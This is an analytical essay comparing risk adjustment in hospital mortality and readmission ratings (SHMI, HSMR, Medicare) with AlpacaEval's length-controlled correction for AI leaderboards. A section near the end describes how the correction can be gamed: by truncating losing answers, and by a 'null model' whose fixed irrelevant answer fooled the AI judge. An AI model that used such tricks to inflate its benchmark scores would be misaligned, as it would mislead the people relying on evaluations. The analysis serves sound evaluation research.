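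The SHMI has never adjusted for palliative care because trusts record it so differently, according to NHS England's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2025). Instead, NHS England publishes, alongside each trust's SHMI, the share of the trust's deaths that have a palliative care code. Nationally, that share rose from 22.0% in 2013 to 25.7% in 2014. Such a large rise in one year probably reflects changes in recording and services more than changes in the patients. Leaving out the adjustment disadvantages trusts that care for many dying people. Since May 2024, the SHMI has excluded hospice sites within ordinary trusts, which reduces this disadvantage.

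Telstra Health UK (2024) dropped the adjustment as well when it introduced a revised ratio, HSMR+. A review it commissioned from Simon Jones, a professor at New York University, had found that the adjustment could bias the results. In a sponsored article, the company reports that the new method changed the performance band of nearly a third of trusts for 2022–23, although the patients and deaths were the same. The company also added a measure of frailty, replaced the Charlson index and cut the number of diagnosis groups from 56 to 41, so it is unclear how many of the bands changed because of the palliative-care adjustment.

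### Mid Staffordshire

The strongest argument for the ratios comes from the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) gives the account of the HSMR's developers, whose unit got most of its funding from Dr Foster. In April 2007 Dr Foster's guide gave the trust a ratio of 127 for 2005–06. Meanwhile, the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, rated the trust favorably, relying largely on the trust's own assessment. The trust responded to the high ratio by putting much of its effort into checking whether poor record-keeping was to blame.

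Further mortality alerts and a campaign by local people led the commission to investigate between March and October 2008. It found poor care that had caused unnecessary deaths, and downgraded the trust to "weak". The ratio had indicated a real problem that the official ratings had not shown. The trust's response shows that a hospital can use a sound statistical criticism as an excuse not to examine its care.

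The later figures give less support to the method. The ratio fell steadily from a peak of 138 in early 2006, even though the crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. Expected deaths had gone up, at least partly because of coding. The average comorbidity score rose from 2.8 in 2006–07 to 4.7 in 2008–09. A similar rise in reported risk led to suspicions of upcoding in New York. Actual deaths fell sharply only after the investigation began, and Bottle and colleagues think even this drop was too large and sudden to be due to better care alone.

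Bottle and colleagues name one other trust, Basildon and Thurrock, where investigators found substandard care behind a high ratio. Two such cases aren't enough to estimate how many high ratios were false alarms. In 2008–09, 59 of 149 English HSMRs lay outside limits that only 0.2% of average hospitals should cross by chance. Some of the 59 were low rather than high, but 59 is far too many to be due to chance. Bottle and colleagues concede that they can't tell from the figures how much of the extra variation comes from care.

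### Signal and noise

Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, argued that a high mortality ratio should not trigger a public inquiry like the one at Mid Staffordshire. Most people who die in hospital would have died under excellent care too, so preventable deaths are hard to detect in overall mortality. Risk adjustment removes only the differences that someone has recorded accurately. The case-mix adjustment fallacy is to assume that any remaining difference must be due to quality of care. People can misinterpret the ratio in this way even when the adjustment has made the comparison fairer.

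Girling and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, worked out how weak the signal is. Their upper limit on the share of the variation in ratios that preventable deaths can explain is

share ≤ (p × v)² / (m² × (1 − R²))

Here p is the share of deaths that are preventable, v is the spread of preventable death rates between hospitals, and m is the spread of total death rates. Both spreads are standard deviations divided by the mean. R² is the share of the variation in total death rates that risk adjustment explains. The researchers took p = 0.06, v = 0.4, m = 0.2 and R² = 0.8 from earlier work, which gives

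(0.06 × 0.4)² / (0.2² × 0.2) = 0.072

For a hospital with 100 deaths, this means preventable deaths typically vary by about 2.4 either way, while the total varies by about 9 even after adjustment. Preventable deaths therefore explain at most about 7% of the variation in ratios, or 8% under a slightly different assumption. At most 9% of the hospitals with the worst 2.5% of ratios would also be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. If 15% of deaths were preventable, that share could reach 30%.

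The 9% figure comes from a harsh test, which counts a hospital as a false alarm if it is in the worst 5% for preventable deaths but outside the worst 2.5%. The estimate of v is also rough, since it comes from a study of harmful events rather than deaths. But Girling and colleagues found that, with 6% of deaths preventable, v would have to be 1.0 for the figure to reach 30%. The worst of 20 typical hospitals would then have, on average, more than 15 times the preventable death rate of the best.

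Studies of actual care give mixed results. Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007), in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, reviewed 36 studies that examined 51 relationships between adjusted death rates and the quality of care. Better care went with lower mortality in 26 of them, with higher mortality in 9, and had no correlation with it in 16. Three of the 26 favorable results depended on a single unusual hospital. These results show that a high ratio is an unreliable guide to poor care. They don't show that care has no effect on adjusted mortality, because a simple count treats small and large studies alike, and small ones can easily miss a real link.

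In 2013 the Keogh review, a government inquiry, used the HSMR and SHMI to select 14 trusts for inspection, and then recommended a direct test of the ratios. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, had experienced doctors read the records of 100 deaths at each of 34 trusts. The doctors judged that 3.6% of the deaths were probably avoidable. Where a trust's HSMR was 10 points higher, its share of avoidable deaths was on average only 0.3 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 0.7), and the result for the SHMI was similar.

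With 3.6% instead of 6%, Girling's formula gives a limit of under 3%. Two doctors reviewing the same record agreed only moderately well, and 100 deaths per trust include only three or four avoidable ones. The study therefore does not rule out a modest link between the ratio and avoidable deaths, but the ratio cannot be treated as a count of them.

### How NHS England uses the SHMI now

NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), released in August, covers 118 trusts, 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths. It places trusts in three bands instead of ranking them. Deaths were higher than expected at 11 trusts, as expected at 99 and lower than expected at eight. Five of the 11 trusts in the high band and seven of the eight in the low band had been in the same band a year earlier. NHS England now presents the SHMI as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation,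 and says it doesn't measure the quality of care. It warns users not to take a low ratio as proof of good care, or to read the gap between observed and expected deaths as the number of avoidable deaths.

The release still carries warnings about the records. Nine trusts had a high percentage of invalid diagnosis codes. Some trusts have also moved their same-day emergency patients to a dataset that the SHMI doesn't use, which may raise those trusts' ratios. The regression counts these patients as emergencies, but many are at little risk, so removing them can reduce expected deaths by more than actual deaths.

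## Medicare's hospital ratings and the test by ambulance assignment

Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, publishes adjusted 30-day death and readmission rates for thousands of hospitals. It added the death rates to its Hospital Compare website in 2008 and the readmission rates in 2009. The rates cover particular conditions, such as heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, whereas England's cover a hospital's whole intake. Since 2012 Medicare has also paid less to hospitals with high readmission rates. *Estimating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance* (van Weenen and Feuerriegel, 2020) puts these penalties at an estimated $563 million.

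### Choosing a measure of illness

A rating body has to choose how to measure the severity of patients' illness before it can adjust for it. In the 1990s, US states and regions used several competing severity measures, which turn a patient's record into a score. In *The Risks of Risk Adjustment*, Iezzoni (1997) applied several commercial measures to the same 11,880 patients with heart attacks, 18,016 with pneumonia, 9,407 with strokes and 7,765 who had bypass surgery. Iezzoni used logistic regression to predict each patient's risk of death from the severity score, then compared actual with expected deaths at each hospital.

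The measures generally assigned higher risks to patients who died than to those who survived. The c statistic, which summarizes how well they did this, ranged from 0.83 to 0.87 for the best measure for each condition, compared with an average of 0.82 for England's SHMI. But the measures often flagged different hospitals as having unusually high or low death rates. One measure's list often had more in common with the unadjusted list than with another measure's.

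This can happen because small differences in predicted risk add up across a hospital's patients. Suppose 24 of a hospital's 200 patients die. If one measure puts the average risk for all 200 at 10%, expected deaths are 20 and the ratio is 1.2. If another puts it at 12%, expected deaths are 24 and the ratio is 1.0. Both measures could still rank the patients by risk equally well.

The c statistic is therefore a poor guide to which hospital ratings are right. Normand and Shahian report that, for heart attacks and heart failure, regressions based on medical records had a higher c statistic than regressions based on insurance claims, but the two gave hospitals similar adjusted death rates. More recently, van Weenen and Feuerriegel used a neural network to predict readmissions from more than 13 million admissions, and got a c statistic 4.1% higher than the standard regression's. They conclude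 that the standard ratings contain systematic errors. That may be true, but better predictions for patients don't by themselves make hospital ratings more accurate.

### Small hospitals

*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) examined Medicare's heart-attack ratings with data on 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals. Each hospital treated between 1 and 2,782 of these patients over two and a half years, with a median of 79. At the smaller hospitals, one or two deaths can greatly change the crude death rate. Arena avoids a similar problem by not listing a model until it has 1,000 votes, but Medicare wants to rate small hospitals too.

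It does this with a hierarchical model, a regression that estimates an effect for every hospital while assuming that these effects come from one common distribution:

log-odds of death = hospital effect + effects of the patient's risk factors

hospital effect ~ Normal(common average, common variance)

The second line pulls each hospital's estimate toward the average, and pulls harder when the hospital has few patients. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simplified version, leaving out risk factors, is

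estimated rate = w × hospital's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = v / (v + s)

Here v is the variance of true death rates between hospitals, and s is the variance that chance adds to this hospital's rate. Suppose the average death rate is 15% and true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Two hospitals with the same crude rate then get quite different estimates.

| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
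| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 25 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 5 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Weight on own rate (w) | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Estimated rate | 15.4% | 18.8% |

Shrinkage can be large in real data. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* covers 43,247 heart-attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals. The hospitals' crude death rates ranged from 3.45% to 17.32%, while the hierarchical model's estimates ranged only from 6.27% to 12.21%.

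Medicare's published rate resembles New York's, except that a prediction takes the place of the observed deaths:

published rate = (predicted rate / expected rate) × national rate

The predicted rate uses the hospital's own effect, shrunk toward the average, and the expected rate uses the average hospital's effect for the same patients. A very small hospital therefore gets a ratio close to 1 almost regardless of its patients' outcomes.

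That would be a sensible guess if small hospitals were as good as large ones on average. George and colleagues argue that small hospitals are worse at treating heart attacks and that Medicare's model assumes there is no difference. Three patients are too few to check the prediction for a single hospital, so the researchers checked the predictions for small hospitals as a group. They fitted the model to two years of data and tested it on the next six months. They took 1,302 patients from the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attacks (at most 23 Medicare cases in three years) and matched each with five patients from the fifth with the most. Before matching, patients at the small hospitals averaged 84 years old, compared with 78 at the large ones, but the matched groups were similar in age and recorded illnesses.

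| 30-day death rate | Smallest hospitals | Matched patients at largest hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted when the average hospital effect depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap was 8.5. Some of the gap may come from health differences that the claims don't record, so small hospitals may not cause all the extra deaths. Even so, the model used the same records and failed to predict how many of these patients would die.

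The remedy in the table's last row pulls a small hospital's rating toward the average for hospitals of its size. An excellent small hospital therefore gets a poor rating because similar hospitals do badly. That rating may still be the best available guess for a patient choosing a hospital, but a hospital facing a financial penalty has more reason to object. Either way, volume should not enter the expected rate, because small hospitals would then be compared only with one another and the ratings would not reflect their higher death rates. Silber, one of George's co-authors, said in 2018 that Medicare had not appreciably changed the model over the previous decade.

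### Complications and conditions present on admission

An adjustment should include the illnesses patients arrive with and leave out those they develop in the hospital. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients who each have a 4% risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. Careless treatment gives 50 of them pneumonia, which raises their risk to 20%. On average 48 patients will die (38 of the other 950 and 10 of the 50), so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.2. If the regression treats the pneumonia as an illness the patients arrived with, expected deaths also rise to 48 and the ratio drops to 1.0.

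Leaving out every condition that might be a complication is unfair in the opposite direction, because a hospital that admits many people who already have pneumonia would get no allowance for them. The adjustment should depend on when each condition began, which an ordinary list of discharge diagnoses doesn't show. Normand and Shahian report that researchers have written many algorithms to guess which diagnoses came first, but none is foolproof. They think the best option with administrative records is for hospitals to mark each diagnosis that was present on admission, as California requires. A rating body can also identify a patient's illnesses from insurance claims made before the admission, which the hospital's treatment can't have affected.

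This rule is another reason to be wary of the c statistic. Complications often predict death very well, so a regression that wrongly includes them will tend to have a higher c statistic than one that leaves them out.

### The dispute over poverty

Adjusting for patients' poverty is more contentious. Supporters argue that hospitals can't control whether patients can afford medicine, get to a follow-up appointment or have someone at home to help. These things particularly affect readmissions, which happen after the patient has left. Without an adjustment, a hospital in a poor area may lose money for problems it didn't cause, and then have less to spend on its patients.

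Opponents reply that poor patients may do worse because their hospitals serve them worse. Normand and Shahian compare adjusting for race or poverty to adjusting for complications. A hospital without translators may have bad results with patients who don't speak English, and adjusting for ethnicity would hide that. They accept adjusting for sex in bypass surgery because women tend to have smaller arteries, which are harder to operate on. They would adjust for race only if biological differences or patients' preferences affected survival.

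Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2019), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, note that Medicare deliberately leaves race and socioeconomic status out of the regression for its hospital measures, much as England's SHMI leaves out deprivation. They also cite a Medicare analysis in which hospitals with many poor or Black patients had a similar range of results to other hospitals. Such hospitals can therefore do well without the adjustment, though their average results may still differ from those of other hospitals. Zubizarreta, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Quality Measurement of Health Care Providers*, do adjust for race, marital status and neighborhood income and education when they compare survival at 600 US cancer practices.

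Adjusting for poverty treats the usual gap in outcomes between poorer and richer patients as beyond a hospital's control, while not adjusting treats the whole gap as the hospital's doing. Hospitals are probably responsible for part of the gap, so neither approach divides responsibility correctly.

Congress settled on a compromise for the readmissions program in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since fiscal year 2019, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their patients who are also enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. It penalizes a hospital for a condition if the hospital's readmission ratio is above the median for its group. Suppose a hospital in a poor area has a ratio of 1.04 and the median for its peer group is 1.05. The old rule would have penalized the hospital because its ratio is above 1, but under the new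 rule it pays no penalty for that condition.

The peer groups change only the penalty. Medicare still does not adjust the readmission ratio for poverty, so the public can see whether hospitals with poor patients have worse results. This is a reasonable way to avoid taking money from hospitals that may not be at fault. But if most hospitals in a peer group give bad care, the median ratio will be high and many of them will escape a penalty, which is what opponents of adjustment feared.

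### Fuller coding and the fall in readmissions

Adjusted readmission rates fell after Congress created the penalties in 2010. Part of the fall came from hospitals listing more of their patients' illnesses, which raises the expected rate, though the program at first got much of the credit.

Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed nearly two-thirds of the fall in adjusted readmission rates to increases in the recorded severity of patients' illnesses. Ody and colleagues (2019) pointed to new electronic standards for insurance claims, introduced at about the same time as the program, which let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. Allowing for the new standards reduced the estimated fall for the penalized conditions by 48%. After a further correction for different starting rates, the fall was no longer distinguishable from the falls in two comparison groups. They concluded that either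 the program had no effect or it reduced readmissions throughout the system.

The penalties gave hospitals a motive for upcoding, but the new claim form would have led them to list more diagnoses even if every hospital were honest. This mainly distorts comparisons over time, as in New York. It distorts comparisons between hospitals less if they all start listing more diagnoses at the same time. Normand and Shahian cite simulations in which missing diagnoses seldom changed which hospitals were flagged as unusual, except when the missing condition was a very strong predictor such as shock or kidney failure.

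### Patients assigned by ambulance

All these adjustments rely on assumptions that can't be tested with the ratings alone. Zubizarreta and colleagues state two that rating bodies usually leave implicit. Among patients with the same recorded traits, the choice of provider must be unrelated to how well they would have done at each provider. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going to every provider. In their cancer data, nearly half of the practices had no patients in at least one relevant category, so any estimate of how such patients would do at those practices is extrapolated from other practices.

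The ideal test would send patients to hospitals at random and see whether those sent to highly rated ones did better. Leaderboard operators can assign AI models to users at random, but nobody can assign heart-attack patients to hospitals that way. Doyle and colleagues came close to random assignment by using the way ambulances reach patients. They built on a design from an earlier paper, *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2015).

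Many American communities have more than one ambulance company. Dispatchers may rotate calls between companies or send the nearest vehicle, and a neighboring company may step in when the local one is busy. The companies tend to favor different hospitals. In a New York City study of patients who lived in the same postal code as a public hospital, fire department ambulances took 64% of their patients to that hospital, while private nonprofit ambulances took 29%. So two neighbors with the same illness can end up in different hospitals because of which company answered the call.

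The study used Medicare claims from 2008 to 2012 for 546,700 ambulance patients with any of 29 conditions, such as strokes and hip fractures, that leave little choice about going to the hospital. To identify such conditions, the researchers looked for diagnoses with about as many admissions per day on weekends as on weekdays. For each patient, they calculated the average rating of the hospitals to which the ambulance company took its other patients. They then estimated two regressions:

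hospital's rating = a × company's average rating + patient and ambulance traits + postal code effect + error

death = b × rating predicted by the first regression + patient and ambulance traits + postal code effect + error

This is an instrumental-variable design. The second regression uses only the part of the difference in ratings that comes from the ambulance company, so it excludes differences that arise because patients or their doctors chose the hospital. The coefficient b is the effect of going to a hospital with a higher rating. The ambulance company strongly influenced which hospital a patient went to. When a company's other patients went to hospitals with death rates 1 point higher, its next patient went to one with a rate about 0.55 points higher.

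The identifying assumption is that, among similar patients from the same postal code, the ambulance company that responds is unrelated to how ill the patient is and affects survival only through the choice of hospital. This would fail if one company tended to get the sickest patients, or if its crews gave better treatment on the way. Recorded illnesses were nearly, but not exactly, the same across companies that favored different hospitals. Companies that favored hospitals with high death rates were about 4 percentage points more likely to provide advanced life support, and the regressions control for this. The earlier paper also found that the choice of company did not affect deaths on the first day, when differences in ambulance care should matter most, but did affect later deaths.

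The researchers scaled each rating so that the results compare a low-rated hospital with one rated two standard deviations higher. The ratings came from earlier years, so a patient's own death could not affect the rating of the hospital that treated them. In the table, "ordinary regression" is a regression that takes the patient's hospital as given, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

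| Difference in rating | Outcome (average) | Ordinary regression | Ambulance design (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate 2.6 points higher | Death within 30 days (17.0%) | +1.1 points | +2.1 points (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Death rate 2.6 points higher | Death within a year (37.2%) | +1.4 points | +2.5 points (0.5 to 4.5) |
| Readmission rate 3.0 points higher | Readmission within 30 days (15.0%) | +1.4 points | +2.7 points (1.3 to 4.1) |
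| Patient satisfaction score 10 points higher | Death within a year (37.2%) | −0.6 points | −2.8 points (−5.0 to −0.6) |

Adjusted ratings therefore predict real differences. When an ambulance company's habits took patients to a hospital with a high adjusted death rate, their risk of dying was higher by about 12% of the average risk. The ambulance estimates are also larger than the ordinary ones, as expected if better hospitals receive patients who are sicker in ways the claims don't record, although the intervals are too wide to be sure.

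This result may be consistent with the English studies, in which hospital-wide death ratios had little connection with avoidable deaths, because the ratings and outcomes differ. Medicare's ratings cover a few conditions and use shrinkage to remove much of the chance variation. The ambulance study counts all deaths, whereas English reviewers looked for individual deaths that better care would probably have prevented. A hospital that slightly improves every patient's chances of survival will have fewer deaths, even if reviewers could not identify any particular patient it saved.

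Doyle and colleagues also looked for signs that one rating improves at the expense of another. A patient who dies can't be readmitted, so more deaths could in theory improve a hospital's readmission rate. They found no significant evidence that patients sent to hospitals with high readmission rates were less likely to die, but they found weak signs that patients sent to hospitals with high death rates were less likely to be readmitted. They were also concerned that hospitals could manipulate a 30-day limit, since another study had found a jump in deaths at day 30 after heart surgery, so they also followed patients for a year.

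The sample represents about 14% of Medicare's hospital admissions, all of them serious emergencies, so the result may not hold for planned operations. Doyle and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings, which worked between 2008 and 2012, could stop working if hospitals gamed them by upcoding or turning patients away.

### Hospital closures and other tests

Ratings can be right about which hospitals are better and still exaggerate the differences between them. *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) tests for this using hospital closures, with more than 20 years of Medicare claims for over 30 million patients. When a hospital closes, its patients go elsewhere, and the ratings of the hospitals involved can be used to predict how much death rates in the area will change. The paper compares this prediction with the actual change from the year before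 the closure to the year after. The main assumption is that the health of local patients doesn't suddenly change at the same time.

Risk adjustment removed most of the error in ratings for deaths and readmissions. Unadjusted ratings exaggerated the differences between hospitals by about 40% for deaths and 30% for readmissions, while adjusted ratings exaggerated them by 7% or less. Adjustment worked much less well for costs and length of stay, where adjusted ratings still exaggerated differences by around 40%. Chandra and colleagues calculated their own ratings, so the favorable result for deaths doesn't fully vindicate the ones Medicare publishes. Their ratings let a hospital's quality depend on its volume and change over time, which addresses the main complaint of George and colleagues.

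*Evaluating Hospital Performance*, a study from Austria, is less favorable to risk adjustment. It uses data from 2005 to 2018 from Upper Austria, where hospitals take turns as the main hospital for new admissions, so the day on which someone falls ill largely determines where they go. The study reports that estimates of hospital performance based on this rota differ substantially from those based on ordinary risk adjustment. The American and Austrian findings can both be right, because ratings may predict outcomes well on average over thousands of hospitals and still be wrong about many individual ones.

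Hull (2018), in *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data*, tried to improve each hospital's rating by combining risk adjustment with estimates from ambulance assignments. The ambulance estimates are less biased but noisy, because few patients at any one hospital provide useful evidence. Hull's method combines the two in much the way that shrinkage combines a hospital's own rate with the average. When Hull simulated Medicare payments based on the combined ratings, largely the same types of hospitals gained as before, but the gains and losses were larger. Hull also found that patients in most areas already tended to go to hospitals that suited their needs, so steering everyone toward the hospital with the best overall rating could help patients less than the ratings suggest.

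## AlpacaEval's correction for answer length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used adjustment of an AI leaderboard. It corrects for the length of models' answers on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with an AI judge. Answer length is something the rated models produce themselves, whereas hospital ratings mostly adjust for facts about patients that predate their treatment.

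AlpacaEval gives every model the same 805 prompts, mostly simple requests in English. A version of GPT-4 Turbo serves as both the judge and the fixed baseline. For each prompt, the judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50%.

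Stanford researchers built AlpacaEval to test their own model, Alpaca, during development. They randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because human raters favored long answers too. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reproduces figures from about 650 prompts, each judged by four people. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a human rater and 69.2% for the original GPT-4 judge. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's rank by making its answers longer.

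### The regression

The correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + c × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term

The model term is a single number for the model's strength relative to the baseline, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

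In the length term, the length difference is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient c measures how strongly the verdicts vary with length. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and flattens out toward 1 and −1, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect. It is 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer.

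The instruction term accounts for the baseline being stronger on some prompts, such as coding prompts, than on others. It multiplies each prompt's difficulty score, which is the same for all models, by a weight specific to the model. Every model answers the same prompts, so this term mainly makes the estimates more precise.

To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probability of winning over all prompts. Suppose the model term is −0.5, c is 0.8 and the instruction term is 0. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has log-odds of −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.11, or a 53% chance of winning. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.5, or a 38% chance.

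The corrected figure keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their win rates add up to 100%, and the baseline gets 50% against itself. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompts' difficulty from all models together, then fit a separate regression for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Each model therefore has its own length coefficient, which avoids the constant-risk fallacy of assuming that length has the same relation to the verdicts for every model. But a model's own answers then determine how much its score is adjusted for length, and this leaves room for manipulation.

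### What the estimate assumes

Dubois and colleagues sometimes call length a confounder, but their causal analysis treats it as a mediator, meaning that the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. Hospital raters try not to adjust for mediators, but the researchers remove the effect of length because they consider it spurious.

The corrected score estimates the controlled direct effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines this as the average change in the outcome when the exposure changes and the mediator stays at a fixed level. For AlpacaEval, the exposure is which model wrote the answer, the outcome is the judge's preference, and the mediator is the answer's length, fixed at the length of the baseline's answer.

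The estimate is valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. The first condition is easy to meet because every model answers the same prompts. For the second, *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* explains that the level of the mediator must be essentially random among cases with the same exposure and the same recorded confounders. In AlpacaEval, this means that the length of a model's answers to prompts of similar difficulty must be unrelated to anything else that affects the verdict.

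That condition is unlikely to hold exactly. For example, a judge might not care about length at all, and the baseline might always write 200 words. A model knows half of the topics well, writes 400 words on each of them and wins 70% of the time. On the other topics it writes 200 words and wins 30% of the time. Its raw win rate of 50% is already fair. But because the model wins more often when it writes more, the regression predicts a win rate of about 30% at equal length. The model's knowledge affects both length and verdict, so the correction penalizes the model for that knowledge. Conversely, a model that rambles about topics it doesn't understand would get a corrected win rate that is too high.

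The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this and describes a training experiment that made a model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average. If hardly any of a model's answers are close to the baseline's length, its corrected win rate is an extrapolation. Zubizarreta and colleagues found the same problem at cancer practices that had no patients of certain kinds.

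### Effect on the scores

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Corrected win rate, concise to verbose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
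| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 percentage points, but its corrected rate by only 10. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, whose corrected rates still varied by about 12 points, compared with 15 and 14 points before correction. Because their corrected rates are higher, the variation fell clearly only as a share of the win rate. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

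The correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against the baseline's 2,049. A Mistral-based model from the company Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places. In general, proprietary models gained, and the biggest losses were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

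The correction also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation between them from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This corresponds to a drop in the typical gap between a model's two ranks from about four places to about two. The increase in correlation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard for testing this correction. Its scores at the time came from unadjusted votes by people, who also favor longer answers, as its operators recognized when they added style control. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and accept that its voters may focus on surface features. The higher correlation suggests that the AI judge favored length more than human voters did, but it can't show that length deserves no credit, which is the assumption behind setting the length term to zero. If human voters overvalue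 length, a leaderboard that removed this bias perfectly could correlate less with their votes than one with the same bias.

### Gaming the correction

Dubois and colleagues anticipated that a developer could game the correction by truncating answers. The developer leaves an answer intact if it beats the baseline's and is about as long, and cuts all the others down to a few characters. The judge rejects the truncated answers, but the model now loses only when its answers are short. The regression therefore estimates a very large length coefficient and predicts that the model would do well if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Like upcoding, the truncation makes a poor result look like the effect of a disadvantage that the adjustment corrects for.

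When the researchers tried this on answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added regularization, a penalty on large length coefficients that is similar in effect to the shrinkage in Medicare's ratings. The regression now attributes poor results to the model first, and to length only where the model term can't explain them. This reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had almost no effect on the scores of models that didn't use the attack.

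A later attack bypassed the length correction. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. The null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% and top scores on two other automated benchmarks. The regression can't prevent this because it is fitted to the judge's verdicts, and here those verdicts were wrong.

### Comparing answers of the same length

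An alternative to regression is to compare answers of similar length. Dubois and colleagues tested a crude version of this, the length-balanced win rate, which gives equal weight to the group of prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the group where it is shorter. They also tried a length-normalized win rate, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

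| | Raw win rate | Length-controlled (regression) | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Relative variation when asked to be concise or verbose | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by truncation attack | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The balanced rate is easy to game because a few good long answers can count for half of the score. The normalized rate is less vulnerable to truncation than the regression, but it can no longer be interpreted simply as a win rate.

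Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed a more careful form of matching called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 Turbo writes five baseline answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the baseline answer in the same band.

They match lengths because length is partly information and partly padding. They split the quality of an answer into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass". They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of content that the prompt doesn't already make predictable. Pasting GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Filling an answer with broad, unrelated details also made it lose. But when the researchers asked for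 a thorough answer, the win rate rose to 65.8%.

The judge therefore rewards more than word count, and a correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes credit for useful information. But pasted copies are obvious padding, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the judge treats fluent filler. According to AlpacaEval's maintainers, it is unclear whether wordier answers are more useful in practice.

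Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work with language models compare the answers. For GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, the human win rate against the usual baseline was 10.8%, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. They see this gap as a flaw in the regression, but the people were comparing short answers with long ones, so their votes included the effect of length that the regression is meant to remove. Their votes on answers of matched length are a fairer test.

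| Answers | Human votes, matched length | Length-controlled rate | Raw rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 29.6% | 35.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 56.0% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 7.2% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 42.0% | 38.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 8.6% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 40.0% | 38.5% | 42.7% |

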